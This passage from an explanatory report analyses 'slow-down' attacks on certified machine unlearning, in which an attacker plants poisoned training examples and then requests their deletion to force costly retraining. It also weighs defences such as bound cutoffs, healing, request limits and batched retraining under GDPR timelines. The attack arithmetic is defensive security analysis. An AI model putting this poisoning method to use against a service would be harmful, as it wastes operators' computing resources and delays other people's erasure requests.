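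A cutoff on the bound would at least limit the damage. If no accepted example could add more than 0.05 to the running total, a threshold of 2.28 would allow about 45 deletions between retrainings, compared with eight under the default attack. This is approximate because every deletion changes the remaining data and therefore the scores. Similar poisoned examples can also make one another harder to detect, because the model fits each one better while the others are still in the training set, which lowers its score.

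Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak propose a different remedy, which they call healing, in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025). The defender keeps spare examples out of training and, after each deletion, trains the model on the spare that most resembles the deleted one. This aims to preserve accuracy when someone uses deletion to make a model worse, but it leaves good data unused until a replacement is needed. It would probably make a slow-down attack worse, because every replacement requires another update.

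### Limits on requests

Each planted example can trigger at most one retraining, so limiting requests also limits the damage. Jasiorski and colleagues point out that studies of such attacks usually leave out honest users, whose requests would be mixed in with the attacker's. The earlier estimates give a rough idea of how much this would weaken a slow-down attack. An ordinary image added about 0.017 to the running total, and a poisoned one about 0.25. If one request in ten is poisoned, the average is 0.04, and retraining comes after about 57 requests, compared with about 130 when none are poisoned. Retraining is then more than twice as frequent, whereas it would be roughly fifteen times as frequent if every request were poisoned.

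A limit on deletion requests per account is easy to enforce, but an attacker can avoid it by opening more accounts. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes requesters by their adaptivity and collectivity, and a slow-down attacker who runs several accounts would presumably count as collective. A limit on total requests can't be avoided this way, but it lets the attacker use up the allowance and delay everyone else. People also have a legal right to erasure, so a company can't simply stop accepting requests.

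The defender can, however, collect deletion requests and process them together. The GDPR generally gives organisations up to a month to respond, and a defender who retrains once a week on the remaining data does the same amount of work however many requests are poisoned. Since the defender already computes the bound for each request, it could also immediately apply deletions that add little to the bound and hold the rest for the next scheduled retraining. This would cap the number of retrainings without rejecting anyone's data, though people with unusual data would wait longer.

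### Deployed systems

As of December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of a slow-down attack on a deployed unlearning service. There also seems to be no published count of services that use certified removal, and no company disclosure that would allow an estimate.

Indirect evidence suggests that few companies use certified unlearning. Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* (2026) describes existing unlearning methods as not yet suitable for routine use in large production systems. In *How Secure Is Forgetting?*, Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues (2025) write that practitioners use methods backed by experiments more than certified ones, but they give no figures. Some European companies with recommender systems used by millions apply deletions only when they next retrain, which can be weekly, so they have no faster deletion method for an attacker to block.

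Unclear rules may be one reason for slow adoption. Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, most of them data scientists at the British bank NatWest, wrote in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) that the regulations do not make clear which guarantee a deletion method needs, making it hard to argue for one kind of certificate over another. A law firm's article, *Machine Unlearning*, notes that unlearning has not yet appeared as a remedy in legal opinions. Unless a court or regulator asks for a certificate, a company has little reason to accept the noise and simpler model that certification brings.

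The lack of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that defenders are safe. There may be hardly any systems to target, and an operator whose system was attacked might notice only a higher computing bill. Researchers have also paid little attention to this kind of harm. Shafi K. P. and colleagues reviewed 32 papers on attacks and unlearning under four headings, none of which concerns running time. They put the slow-down attack under backdoors, although it plants no hidden behaviour in the model.
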